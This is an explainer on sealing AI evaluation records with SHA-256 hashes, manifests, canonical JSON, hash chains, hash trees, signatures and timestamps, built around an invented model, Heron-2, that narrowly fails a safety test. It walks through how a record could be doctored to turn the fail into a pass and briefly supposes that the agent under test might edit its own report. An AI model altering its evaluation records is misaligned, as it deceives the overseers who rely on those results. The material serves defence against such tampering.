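# Sealing AI evaluation records with cryptographic hashes: what a seal proves and what it does not

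## Evaluation records and cryptographic hashes

An evaluation tests an AI system under fixed conditions. Someone gives the system a set of questions or tasks, grades its responses and reports a result, which a company may use to decide whether to release the system. The software that runs the test, called the harness, saves the test questions, the system's answers, the scores and the settings in a set of files called the evaluation record. These are ordinary files, so anyone with permission to write to the disk can change them, and an altered file may look no different from an untouched one.

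A cryptographic hash function makes such a change detectable. It is a public procedure that turns a file of any practical size into a short value of fixed length, called the digest. If the evaluator publishes the digest on the day of the test, it acts as a seal on the record, because anyone who later receives a copy of the file can compute the copy's digest and compare the two. A match shows that the copy is identical to the file the evaluator hashed, but not that the evaluator recorded the test honestly.

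### What a record holds

Take an invented case. An evaluator gives a language model, Heron-2, a safety test of 500 questions, each of which asks for help with something harmful. A refusal scores 1 and a helpful answer scores 0. Evaluator and developer have agreed beforehand that the model passes at 95%, which means 475 refusals. Heron-2 refuses 471 times, or 94.2%, and fails. The harness leaves four files:

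| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Items | The 500 test questions, each with a number |
| Outputs | For each question, the exact prompt that the harness sent and the model's full answer |
| Scores | A 0 or 1 for each question, and the total, 471 |
| Settings | The model's name and version, its standing instructions, the degree of randomness in its answers, the harness version, the grading rule, the pass threshold, and the start and end times |

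An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a database or a web browser, needs a fuller record because its actions matter as well as its answers. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. At each step, the agent returns the answer a user would see, a list of its tool calls, some audit evidence about why it acted as it did and, optionally, logs. A separate configuration file holds the grading criteria, the expected tool calls and the thresholds for success. A tool-call entry has fields for the tool's name and arguments but none for its reply, so a reader could learn that an agent searched a customer database, and for what, but not what the database returned.

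Some entries in a record do not come from the harness. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for evidence about the decisions of AI systems, includes an experimental exporter for LightEval, an evaluation harness from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The exporter hashes LightEval's result file and any logs or raw outputs the user supplies. It also requires a second file in which someone declares facts that software should not guess, including the evaluator's independence, the level of access to the model, the safeguards, and the run times with their time zone. In the Heron-2 record, anyone can add up the scores again, but the words "independent evaluator" would be something a person typed, and a hash does not show this difference.

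An evaluation record also needs to show when the test itself failed. If the harness crashes on question 212, neither 0 nor 1 is the right score. *AIREP* therefore keeps "not run" and "not measured" separate from a pass. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) defines seven states for a claim about an agent's behaviour, three of which record that the evaluation failed, not the agent. Its proposed record also links each claim to the evidence for it, so a 0 on a question would point to the exact words in the answer that count as help. The record includes the test's limitations, the release recommendation and a digest.

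### Who might want to change it, and how

Heron-2 missed the threshold by four questions, so a small edit is enough to turn its fail into a pass. Someone could change four scores from 0 to 1, or delete five of the 29 failed questions, since 471 out of 495 is 95.2%. They could also leave the scores alone and lower the threshold in the settings file from 95% to 94%. Or, if an older and more cautious model, Heron-1, refused 483 times on the same test, they could put Heron-2's name on that run.

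Some of these edits are easier than others for a reader to catch without cryptography. A changed score contradicts the recorded answer unless the editor rewrites the answer too, and a missing question leaves a gap in the numbering. The new threshold and the new name don't contradict anything else in the files.

The evaluator has a motive to alter the records if its next contract depends on a satisfied client. The developer has an obvious motive too, and may hold the files because the test ran on its computers. An intruder might want to make a competitor's model look worse. The agent under test may itself have write access. By default, the software that Wattamwar and colleagues released starts the agent as a separate process and exchanges messages with it directly. Unless someone has restricted the agent's permissions, an agent with file tools might be able to access the report as easily as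 any other file on the machine.

An evaluator may have an honest reason to edit a record, such as finding that the grader mistook a sarcastic refusal for help, or needing to remove somebody's personal data. The digest changes in the same way whether an edit is honest or fraudulent, so an honest correction belongs in a new file next to the old one.

### How a hash function works

SHA-256 is the usual choice for sealing files. NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines it in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), and the later edition, Dang's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), did not change the technical specification. The function accepts any file shorter than 2^64 bits (over two million terabytes) and produces a 256-bit digest, normally written as 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f.

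Nothing about the procedure is secret. Eastlake and Hansen (2011), in *US Secure Hash Algorithms (SHA and SHA-based HMAC and HKDF)*, published complete program code for it. Suppose the file holds only the three letters "abc", which take up 24 bits. The program appends a single 1, then 423 zeros, then the file's length as a 64-bit number, and this makes one block of 512 bits. It starts from eight fixed 32-bit words, which come from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. Over 64 rounds it mixes the block into those words, and then it adds the result to the words it started from. With a longer file, the output for one block becomes the starting point for the next, so a change anywhere in the file carries through to the end. For "abc" the digest is:

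`ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad`

Every correct program gives this value, so a reader can use it to test software before relying on it. The web page *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* lists more such values. One is for a text of about a gigabyte, and its digest is the same length as that of "abc". Another is for an empty file, and its digest begins `e3b0c442 98fc1c14`. An evaluator who publishes a digest with this beginning has almost certainly sealed an empty file.

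A change of one character alters the whole digest. Sigma Prime's *what is proof of work*, an explainer about Bitcoin, which uses the same function, gives the digests of the single characters "1" and "2":

`6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b`

`d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35`

The two digests match at three of their 64 positions. Two unrelated digests would match at four on average, so nothing in these two shows that the inputs were nearly identical. The practical drawback is that comparing digests can show that a file changed, but not where or by how much, so a reader can't tell whether one score in the Heron-2 record was altered or 500.

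### Three security properties

There are far more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest. The seal works because nobody can find such files. NIST calls a hash algorithm secure when it is "computationally infeasible" to find a message for a given digest, or to find two different messages with the same digest. Cryptographers usually add a third requirement, that it be infeasible to find a different message with the same digest as a given message.

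A cryptographic hash function is preimage resistant, meaning that it is hard to recover a file from its digest alone. The evaluator can therefore publish the digest of the test questions and keep the questions secret. This protection fails when the reader can guess the content. If a file contains only the total score, there are only 501 possibilities, and a reader with a laptop can hash them all in a moment and find the match.

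It is also hard to find a second file with the same digest as a given file. This property, called second-preimage resistance, prevents an intruder from replacing the scores file with a different one that matches the digest the evaluator has already published.

Collision resistance is a stronger requirement. It should be hard to find any two files with the same digest, even for someone who can choose both. An evaluator who plans a fraud in advance would attack this property by preparing one Heron-2 record that fails and one that passes, then varying harmless details in each until a failing version and a passing version share a digest. The evaluator would publish that digest and later produce whichever record was more useful.

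An attacker who can choose both files needs far fewer attempts to find a match. Among n files there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2^256, so a match becomes likely at around 2^128 files. Either of the other two attacks takes about 2^256 attempts by trial and error. Even 2^128 attempts are out of reach. That is about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that computed a billion billion digests a second would need about ten trillion years. These figures assume that no shortcut exists. Nobody has proved that for SHA-256, and confidence in it rests on more than two decades of failed public attacks on the full function. Some older hash functions turned out to have shortcuts.

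### Five separate questions

A reader can use a matching digest to answer one question about the Heron-2 record, but only if they trust the copy of the digest. They need other evidence to answer four more questions.

- Is the record unchanged since someone sealed it? (integrity)
- Was it true when the harness wrote it, so that Heron-2 really gave these 500 answers? (truth)
- Is it complete, with no failed question and no earlier failed run left out? (completeness)
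- Does repeating the analysis or the run give the same result within a stated tolerance? (reproducibility)
- Is its origin known: who ran which test on which model, when and how? (provenance)

A valid seal does not show that a record is true or complete. A forger can invent 500 refusals and hash the file, and the seal will still be valid. An evaluator who runs the test six times and seals only the best run has a true record of that run but a misleading set of results. *MemStrata* (2026), which reports high accuracy on two benchmarks, acknowledges that its own hashes and signatures detect changes relative to the trusted release but do not stop a malicious reporter from fabricating a run or selecting favourable outcomes outside the harness. It asks third parties who report results to publish the full requests and responses, the model's identity, the grader's configuration and all failures.

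The same passage mentions another trick, using answers the reporter already knows, which fits the list less well. If the developer trained Heron-2 on the 500 test questions, the record could still be unchanged, true, complete, reproducible and of known origin, but the score would be little evidence of how the model handles questions it has not seen. The five questions cover the record but not whether the test measures what it is said to measure, which depends on the test's design.

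An intact record can still be false even after checks on its evidence pass. Bousetouane's specification labels a claim "proven" only if program code or a human made the decision and the evidence can show what the agent did. He adds that the label does not mean ground truth, because the check or the archive it reads can be wrong.

### Records without a seal

New evaluation software can still lack protection against edits to its reports. In August 2026 Wattamwar and colleagues wrote that the current release of their own protocol produces "unsigned JSON and HTML artifacts that any party in the chain could edit". (JSON is a text format for data, and HTML is the format of web pages.) Other tools use those reports. One command reads a series of them, computes the trend in the pass rate and can block a software update when the rate falls. Somebody who lowered the pass rate in an old report could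 therefore hide a later decline.

This is modest evidence about the whole field, because the protocol is experimental and its developers report no use at scale outside their own testing. But they designed it to work with four widely used agent frameworks and to supply data for compliance audits, and still left signing for later. At the least, developers of such software do not yet have to include a seal from the start.

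They plan to hash the configuration file, the agent version and the model identifiers, and to cryptographically sign the report. An outside evaluator could then check that a published result belongs to the configuration and agent version it names, which they call the minimum precondition for independent auditing. The plan would establish less about the model, because the hash of an identifier fixes only a name and doesn't show which model ran under it. They also want to store the expected answers in a form that the software can verify but the developers cannot read. A plain hash would not hide short answers well. If the only options are "refuse" and "comply", a developer can hash both and see which one matches the stored hash, unless the software mixes a secret random value into each answer before hashing it.

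Even when a record has a hash, the hash may have been computed too late to detect earlier changes. The exporter in *AIREP* computes its digests from files that LightEval has already written to disk. If someone raises four scores between the end of the run and the export, the exporter hashes the altered file, and that file passes every later check against the digest.

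## How a record is sealed and how a reader checks it

A seal cannot reveal an edit that came before it, so the harness should seal the record as soon as the run ends. For the four Heron-2 files it would take these steps:

1. Rewrite each file in canonical form, a fixed way of writing data as bytes, so that equal content always gives an equal digest.
2. Hash each file with SHA-256.
3. Write a manifest, a short file that lists the four file names with the digest of each, and names the hash function and the canonical form.
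4. Hash the manifest.
5. Publish the manifest's digest.

That 64-character value covers all four files. If someone changes a score, the scores file no longer matches its line in the manifest. If they also change that line, the manifest no longer matches the published value.

### Canonical form

Two programs could save part of Heron-2's settings like this:

```
{"threshold": 0.950, "model": "Heron-2"}
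{"model":"Heron-2","threshold":0.95}
```

Any program that reads JSON finds the same model name and threshold in both lines, but their digests differ because the field order, the spaces and the extra zero are all bytes in the file. A database that returns the fields in a new order, or an editor that adds spaces on saving, would therefore make the seal check fail without changing any content.

*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020; RFC 8785) defines a single way to write any JSON data. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names at every level, writes each number in one standard form and stores the result in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. For example, 4.50 becomes 4.5, and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Lists keep their order because the same 500 answers in a different order could be a different record. The second line above is already in this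 form.

The scheme reads every number in the format that most programming languages use for decimals, which is exact for whole numbers only up to about nine quadrillion. Above that, it rounds some whole numbers to a neighbour. If two runs had the numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993, both would be read as the first, and somebody could swap one for the other without changing the digest. The specification recommends writing such long numbers as text.

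The scheme also forbids repeating a field name within an object, because one program might then read a score of 0 and another a score of 1. The value "not a number", which some software writes when a calculation fails, must stop the process with an error, so the harness needs another way to mark a question that crashed. The scheme leaves text unchanged, so text that looks the same on screen can give different digests. For example, the letter é can be stored as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent.

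The manifest has to name the canonical form because there is more than one. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) uses nearly the same rules as RFC 8785 for a record of hardware benchmarks, but it adds a line break at the end of each object, and that extra byte changes every digest.

An evaluator can also skip this step, hash the files as stored and ask everyone to pass on exact copies. This is simpler and works for screenshots and other files that are not JSON, but the seal can break when a program saves a file again.

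### The reader's check

The reader first gets the manifest's digest from the place where the evaluator published it, not from the folder with the files. Anyone who altered the files could have altered a digest stored next to them. Then the reader can:

1. Hash the manifest and compare all 64 characters with the published value.
2. Check that the folder holds exactly the files that the manifest lists.
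3. Hash each file, in the canonical form that the manifest names, and compare the result with the manifest.
4. Recompute whatever follows from the files, such as the total of 471.

The recomputation is not part of the seal, but it takes seconds and would expose a record whose total never agreed with its scores.

If the manifest fails, the reader can't rely on any digest in it. If the manifest passes and only the scores file fails, the reader can still use the other three files and knows which one to ask about. The mismatch doesn't show which line changed, who changed it, when, or whether they meant to. A mismatch can be innocent, for example when a program converts a file between the Windows and Linux line endings, which changes bytes throughout the file but leaves the text looking the same.

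A reader whose copy does not match the seal can ask the evaluator for a new one. If the new copy matches, a file-comparison program will show what differs in the bad one. If no matching copy survives, the original content is lost, because nobody can rebuild a file from its digest.

### Hash chains

A manifest suits a finished run, but an agent may work for days, and someone could edit the first day's log before the run ends. A hash chain seals each entry as the harness writes it, because each entry's digest covers both the entry and the previous entry's digest.

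A toy version is small enough to work by hand. It uses the rule

h = (31 × previous h + score) mod 997

where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997, and the first "previous h" is 1. Suppose a model takes four tests and scores 62, 71, 58 and 90.

| Entry | Score | Sum | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 31 × 1 + 62 = 93 | 93 |
| 2 | 71 | 31 × 93 + 71 = 2,954 | 960 |
| 3 | 58 | 31 × 960 + 58 = 29,818 | 905 |
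| 4 | 90 | 31 × 905 + 90 = 28,145 | 229 |

The evaluator publishes 229. If someone later changes the 71 to 81, the values become 93, 970, 218 and 866, and a reader who recomputes the chain gets 866 instead of 229.

But the toy chain is easy to forge. After the change to 81, the forger needs a third entry that brings h back to 905. 31 × 970 is 30,070, which leaves a remainder of 160, so the third entry must be 905 − 160 = 745. The chain then ends in 229 again.

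A score of 745 would look odd on a test out of 100, so a more careful forger could instead lower the second score from 71 to 70 and raise the third from 58 to 89. The lower second score reduces the next sum by 31, and the higher third score adds 31 back. Both new scores look normal and the total has risen by 30, but the final value is still 229.

The forgery works because the toy hash only multiplies and adds, so the forger can find the missing entry by subtraction. Even without the algebra, there are only 997 possible values to try. With SHA-256, the forger must also find an entry that gives the old digest when it follows the altered one. But SHA-256 has 64 rounds that combine addition with operations on single bits, and nobody knows how to solve them for a chosen digest. The forger would have to guess about 2^256 times, and an entry that worked would almost certainly be gibberish.

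Software for real records follows the same pattern. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a trial log with one JSON entry per line. Each entry holds an event, its time, the previous entry's digest and its own. The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous digest. A checking program replays the chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred.

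A chain can sometimes show where an edit is, which a single digest cannot. If someone changes 71 to 81 in the toy and leaves the stored values alone, the check fails at entry 2, where it computes 970 instead of the stored 960. But someone who can write to the log can also recompute the values from that entry onward. The stored values are then 93, 970, 218 and 866, which are consistent with the edited entries. A reader needs the published final value, 229, to detect this change, and still can't tell which entry changed. If someone deletes the fourth entry, the remaining three still form a valid chain ending in 905, so the evaluator has to publish the last value rather than an earlier one.

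### What a chain costs

Nakrani (2026) measured the overhead of a chain in AuditWeave, a small open-source library for recording AI-assisted work. The library has six types of event, including a source document, a model's output, a decision and a person's sign-off. Each event lists the earlier events it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the evidence.

Sealing adds too little time to justify leaving a record unsealed. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, against 0.24 microseconds for adding it to a plain, unprotected list. That is 93 times as long, but a model typically needs tens or hundreds of milliseconds for one answer. At 22.42 microseconds each, the harness would take about 11 milliseconds to seal all 500 of Heron-2's answers. Recording took somewhat longer in larger logs, at 38.90 microseconds per event in a log of 100,000 events, and checking that whole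 log took 1.21 seconds on one processor core.

Nakrani also damaged 2,000 freshly built logs in four equal groups, by editing an event, swapping two events, deleting one or inserting a forged one. The check caught all 2,000. This confirms that the code does what the design implies, but the test simulated only a weak tamperer, who did not recompute the rest of the chain. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute it, and proposes publishing the last digest somewhere outside that person's control, but leaves this to future work.

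### Hash trees

To check one entry of a chain against the published value, a reader also needs every later entry. This is a problem when a reader disputes a single answer and the evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, solves this by combining digests in pairs.

Take four answers with the digests A, B, C and D:

```
              root = H(AB, CD)
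             /                \
      AB = H(A, B)        CD = H(C, D)
       /       \           /       \
      A         B         C         D
```

The evaluator publishes only the root. To prove that the third answer was in the record, the evaluator gives the reader that answer and the digests D and AB, which form an inclusion proof. The reader hashes the answer to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD and compares the result with the published root. For a different answer to pass this check, a forger would need a hash collision in at least one of these steps.

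The proof grows slowly because each additional digest doubles the number of answers the tree can hold. Heron-2's 500 answers need nine digests, and a million answers need 20. The reader sees one answer and cannot read the other 499.

The harness should mix a secret random value into each leaf, as with any short answer, so that the reader cannot guess a neighbouring score from D. It should also mark leaves and pairs differently. Otherwise, someone could present the joined text of A and B as an answer and get a valid proof for something that was never in the record. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, prevents this by putting a byte of value 0 before each leaf and a byte of value 1 before each pair.

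### Linking printed numbers to their evidence

A seal on the files does not cover a press release about them. If the Heron-2 files are intact but the published summary misstates the refusal rate as 96.2%, every digest still matches. The benchmark record that Alpay and Başaran published in June 2026 closes this gap for their own paper on the speed and accuracy of graphics processors by linking every number in the paper to the measurements behind it.

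The record has four kinds of node, and each node stores the digests of the nodes it depends on:

- An observation is one measurement, with the settings and the state of the device at the time.
- A reduction is a simple calculation on observations, such as a median, together with its result.
- A claim is a number as the paper prints it, with its unit and tolerance.
- The root lists the claims that the paper displays.

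One claim, for instance, is that a certain Nvidia card multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers at 242.4 trillion operations per second. The claim points to a reduction, the median of 24 repeats, and the reduction points to the observations from those repeats, 24 of the 240 in all. In the Heron-2 case, the claim would be "94.2%", the reduction would be 471 divided by 500, and the observations would be the 500 scores.

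A reader can audit the record offline, without the graphics card, using only a standard installation of Python. The program recomputes the digest of every node, checks that every link leads to a node in the archive, and repeats every reduction. The 70 claims also form a hash tree, so a reader who cares about only one number can check that claim against the tree's root with 7 hashes. Six would be too few, because a tree with six levels holds at most 64 claims.

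Alpay and Başaran prove that if anyone alters a byte of any node, the audit fails unless that person can produce a SHA-256 collision. A changed observation no longer matches its stored digest. If the editor updates the reduction that refers to it, the reduction's digest changes too, so the editor must then update the claim and finally the root. A forger who rebuilt the entire archive would have a consistent record with a different root, which a reader can detect only by comparing it with a copy of the original root they already hold.

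The check also depends on how much of the root the reader compares. The paper prints only the first 16 of 64 characters, 1303d007503848af. A dishonest author could create two versions of an archive whose roots share their first 16 characters in about 2^32 (four billion) attempts, which is easy on an ordinary computer. Readers should compare the full value in the archive's manifest, and whoever publishes a digest should print all of it.

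### The argument from a match

"The digests match, so the record is unchanged" is a short argument with several premises:

1. The digest in the reader's hands is the one that the evaluator computed when sealing the record.
2. The reader hashed the copy correctly, with the same function and the same canonical form.
3. Everything the reader means by "the record" was in the files that the evaluator hashed.
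4. Nobody had two different files with that digest.

If all four hold, the reader's copy has the same content as the record the evaluator sealed.

Whether the reader has the right digest depends on who has held the published copy since publication, which hashing cannot check. Correct hashing is the easiest condition to ensure. An honest mistake nearly always produces a false alarm, because two unrelated digests practically never match by accident. The main risk is a checking program that reports a match regardless of its input. A reader can test for this by changing one character in a spare copy of the record and confirming that the program reports a mismatch.

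A bigger problem is that a sealed file can refer to content it doesn't contain. Suppose Heron-2's settings file gives the grading rule as a web address. The evaluator hashed the address but not the page, so the developer could rewrite the rule and every digest would still match. The evaluator can prevent this by saving the text of the rule in the record before sealing it.

The premise about two files with one digest is the only one that concerns cryptography, and formal proofs about seals rely on it. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) defines tamper detection as a game in which an attacker tries to get an altered record past the check. It proves that its construction, which hashes the evidence and signs the result, is secure in this sense if the hash function resists collisions and nobody can forge the signature. If the hash function is weak,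 the first condition is false and the proof offers no protection.

### Twelve election winners with one digest

In November 2007 Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 games console to predict the next president. To avoid influencing voters, they wrote, they would keep the prediction secret until after the election. They published its digest under MD5, a hash function then in wide use:

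`3D515DEAD7AA16560ABA3E9DF05CBC80`

The same page then explained that they had prepared twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner and all with this digest. They released ten, including ones naming John McCain, Barack Obama, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey, and kept two hidden as a challenge to readers. After the election they could have shown the file naming the winner and thrown the others away.

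Each file contained an invisible image with room for random-looking data. The method takes two files with different contents and creates a collision by computing data for each image that brings MD5 to the same internal state in both files. Adding the same data to the end of both files then keeps their digests equal. The researchers made pairs of files collide, then made the pairs collide with each other, until all twelve files shared one digest after eleven collisions. One collision took less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and a desktop computer. They started with eight files and later added four without redoing any earlier work.

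A dishonest evaluator could do the same with a failing and a passing Heron-2 record. An agent's record, with its screenshots and long random identifiers, has plenty of room for such filler. Inspecting one record would not reveal the other, just as each PDF contained only one candidate's name and no trace of the other eleven files. A digital signature would not help either, since it covers the digest and not the file. Stevens and colleagues published a signature that was valid for all twelve PDFs.

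The researchers made all twelve files before they published the digest, so the demonstration doesn't show that anyone can match a digest that already exists. An intruder would have to do that to replace an honest evaluator's record after it is sealed, and the known attacks of this kind on MD5 are still only theoretical. An old MD5 seal therefore gives some protection against outsiders but none against its own author, who in an audit may well be the person under suspicion.

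### Which hash functions are safe now

MD5 is unsafe for sealing, and its weakness was public by 2004, three years before the PlayStation demonstration. Stevens and colleagues expected its successor, SHA-1, to fail too. It did in 2017, when researchers published two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 digest. SHA-256 and its longer variant, SHA-512, remain safe, as do the newer SHA-3 and BLAKE3.

Cryptographers measure progress against SHA-256 by attacking versions with fewer than its 64 rounds. For about 12 years, the best collision attack reached 31 rounds. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought collisions for 35 rounds within practical reach. In June 2026, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attack on 36 rounds to about 2^58 computations, which is also practical,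 and reached 38 rounds with about 2^104 computations. The same method gave no useful attack on 39 rounds of SHA-256.

Even the attack on 38 rounds would take some 800,000 years on a machine that computes a billion billion digests a second. The full function has 26 more rounds. The margin is still wide, but it shrank more in 2026 than in the decade before.

AI systems have also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days earlier, US security agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Neither statement names the affected systems, so SHA-256 could be among them, but indirect evidence suggests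 it is not. The advice is to move faster to the post-quantum standards, which replace methods for exchanging keys and signing, not hash functions. The companies say the flaws do not affect those standards. One of the standards is a signature method built entirely from hash functions, with SHA-256 among the options, so a serious break of SHA-256 would probably have affected it.

Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argues that hash functions are a poor target for AI. Many methods for digital signatures and key exchange rely on clean mathematical structure, and an insight into that structure can break them. Designers of hash functions try to remove such structure, leaving a long sequence of simple operations with no better description. The attacks that work rely on statistical patterns, which researchers have already searched for at length. He notes that Anthropic's model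 Claude Mythos improved an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, a standard cipher, but found no attack on the full cipher.

Aumasson helped design BLAKE3, so he has a stake in the answer, and he wrote in July, before the December announcements. But those announcements fit his argument, since the companies attribute the flaws to the underlying mathematics and offer standards with different mathematics as the fix. His argument is still a forecast about systems that are improving fast. An evaluator who needs a seal to last for decades should plan to rehash the old records with a newer function and publish the new digests while SHA-256 is still secure.

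### Correcting a sealed record

Suppose the evaluator finds that the grader misread a sarcastic refusal on question 88. The score should be 1, which makes the total 472, or 94.4%, and the result is still a fail. If the evaluator overwrote the old score, a reader who had kept the old digest could not tell the correction from fraud.

To correct a score, the evaluator should leave the old files and manifest unchanged and add new files. A correction file gives the old manifest's digest, the question, the old and new scores, the reason, the date and the name of the person responsible. A second scores file holds the new total. A new manifest lists all the files, old and new, and the evaluator publishes its digest next to the earlier one. Anyone can then check both versions and see that they differ in one score.

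The text of RFC 8785 (Rundgren et al.) has not changed since June 2020, although two verified corrections have since appeared. A separate version incorporates the corrections, with a notice that it "may not be used as a reference".

A record can also include failed attempts. Alpay and Başaran document a case in which a calculation in 8-bit arithmetic had an error of 1.58 × 10^-3, more than twice the limit of 6.06 × 10^-4. Their program flagged it, repeated the calculation at higher precision and got an error of 2.74 × 10^-4, which passed. The record keeps both results and the decision on each, so a reader can see that the first attempt failed, which the final result alone would not show.

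Their format also lets a later record extend an earlier one by including its digest, and two later records may extend the same one. An evaluator could therefore issue two contradictory corrections to the same record and show each client the more convenient one. It is safer to keep all corrections in a single chain, where each includes the digest of the one before it, and to publish the latest digest after each correction.

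Personal data is harder to handle because the evaluator may have a duty to delete the original. If a customer's name appears in one of Heron-2's answers and the record has only a digest for the whole outputs file, removing the name breaks the seal on all 500 answers. With a hash tree, the evaluator can delete just that answer and the random value hashed with it, keep the resulting leaf digest, and append a note about the deletion. Without the random value, nobody can test guesses at the name against the digest. The reader can still check the other 499 answers against the published root and see that one was deleted.

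## Fixing the date and keeping the digest out of the author's hands

All of these checks compare a record with a digest that the evaluator published earlier. Suppose the evaluator never published one, and only saved the manifest's digest in a text file in the same folder as the Heron-2 record. Someone who can write to that folder and wants the model to pass would take these steps:

1. Change four failed scores from 0 to 1, so that the total rises from 471 to 475.
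2. Replace the four matching answers with refusals.
3. Hash the altered scores and outputs files and put the new digests in the manifest.
4. Hash the manifest and overwrite the old digest in the text file.

Hashing requires no secret, so anyone who can edit the record can also seal it again in less than a second. A reader who then checks the folder finds that every digest matches and that the scores add up to 475, exactly the 95% that Heron-2 needed.

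The evaluator therefore needs an anchor, which is a copy of the digest, usually dated, that the record's author cannot change. An email is the simplest kind. If the evaluator emails the digest to the developer as soon as the test ends, neither can change the other's copy. But if they later disagree about which digest the email contained, an outsider can't easily tell who is lying.

### Signatures

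A digital signature settles that dispute. The evaluator has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. It signs the manifest's digest with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. The person who edited the folder can still recompute every digest but can't sign the new manifest. If the evaluator later produces a different manifest, the developer can show the original with a signature that only the evaluator could have made.

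A signature does not stop the evaluator from editing and backdating a record before anyone else has a copy, because the evaluator can sign the altered version. The reader has to trust the evaluator to date the record honestly and to protect the signing key. If the key is on the computer that runs the harness, an intruder or the agent under test may be able to use it.

Once an evaluator's signing key leaks, nobody can distinguish the evaluator's old signatures from backdated forgeries. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposes getting an independent timestamp for the record and its signature together, which can show that the signature existed before the leak and so wasn't forged with the leaked key.

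### Timestamping authorities

A timestamping authority is a service that signs digests together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines RFC 3161, the protocol most of these authorities use. The evaluator's software sends the manifest's digest, the name of the hash function and, usually, a fresh random number. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs everything and returns it as a token. The software then checks that the token contains the right digest and the same random number, because a mismatch could mean that somebody is replaying an old reply.

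The authority never sees the record. Under the protocol, it may not examine the digest beyond checking its length, or name the requester in the token. It would stamp the digest of any file in the same way. A token for the Heron-2 manifest is therefore evidence that the manifest existed by a certain time, but not evidence of who ran the test or whether a test took place.

To backdate a record, a dishonest evaluator now needs the authority's help or its private key. Anyone who stole that key could issue tokens for any date, so after a theft readers cannot trust any token signed with it, including the genuine ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a log of every token it issues, or that the evaluator get tokens from two authorities. Getting the second token takes one extra request, and a forger would then have to compromise both authorities.

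### Linked timestamps

An authority could also lie about the date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes making each timestamp depend on the ones before it, to get correct dates even from a dishonest service. When a client submits a digest, the service returns a signed certificate with a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the digest and linking data from the previous certificate. After the next request, the service also tells the client who made that request.

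Suppose that on Friday the evaluator bribes the service to backdate a new record to Monday, between certificates 412 and 413. The owner of certificate 413 already has it, and its linking data comes from 412, so the service would need a hash collision to fit the new record between them. A suspicious reader can ask the owner of 413 for their certificate, then the owner of 414, and so on. The service can't issue a certificate for a future date either, because that certificate would have to include digests that other clients haven't sent yet. The only fraud left is to invent a chain of fake clients long enough that the reader gives up before reaching a real one.

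This scheme relies on clients to keep their certificates and answer questions years later. Bayer and colleagues reduced that burden by combining many requests in a hash tree and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has 2018 photographs of Haber with the then-current hash in the New York Times. To backdate a record, a forger would have to replace that day's paper in every library that kept it. The reader still has to trust that the newspaper printed the same value in every copy, and that the service didn't turn away clients it disliked.

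Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. The digest seeds a random draw of witnesses from a public directory, and each witness signs the digest with the time. A cheater would have to keep varying a harmless detail of the record until the draw picked only accomplices. If half the people in the directory are accomplices, this takes about 2^k attempts for k witnesses. With 20 witnesses that is about a million attempts, which a laptop can make in seconds, but with 100 it is about 10^30. The scheme needs a large directory of people who respond promptly, which would be hard to assemble for AI evaluations alone.

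### The Bitcoin blockchain

Bitcoin is a digital currency that records payments in a public ledger, the blockchain, and thousands of computers keep copies of it. About every ten minutes, one of them adds a block of new payments. The block's header contains the approximate time, the root of a hash tree over the payments and the digest of the previous header, so the blocks form a hash chain. Adding a block takes an enormous number of hash computations. To change an old block, someone would have to redo that work for it and every later block, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

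A Bitcoin payment has room for a digest, and OpenTimestamps uses that space. Todd released it as a public test version in 2016 (*OpenTimestamps Announcement*). The evaluator's software sends a digest to public servers. The servers combine the digests that arrive within each second into a hash tree, and later put one value covering many trees into a single payment. The evaluator's proof is a list of hashing steps that leads from its file to a block header. One payment can cover any number of files, so the service is free.

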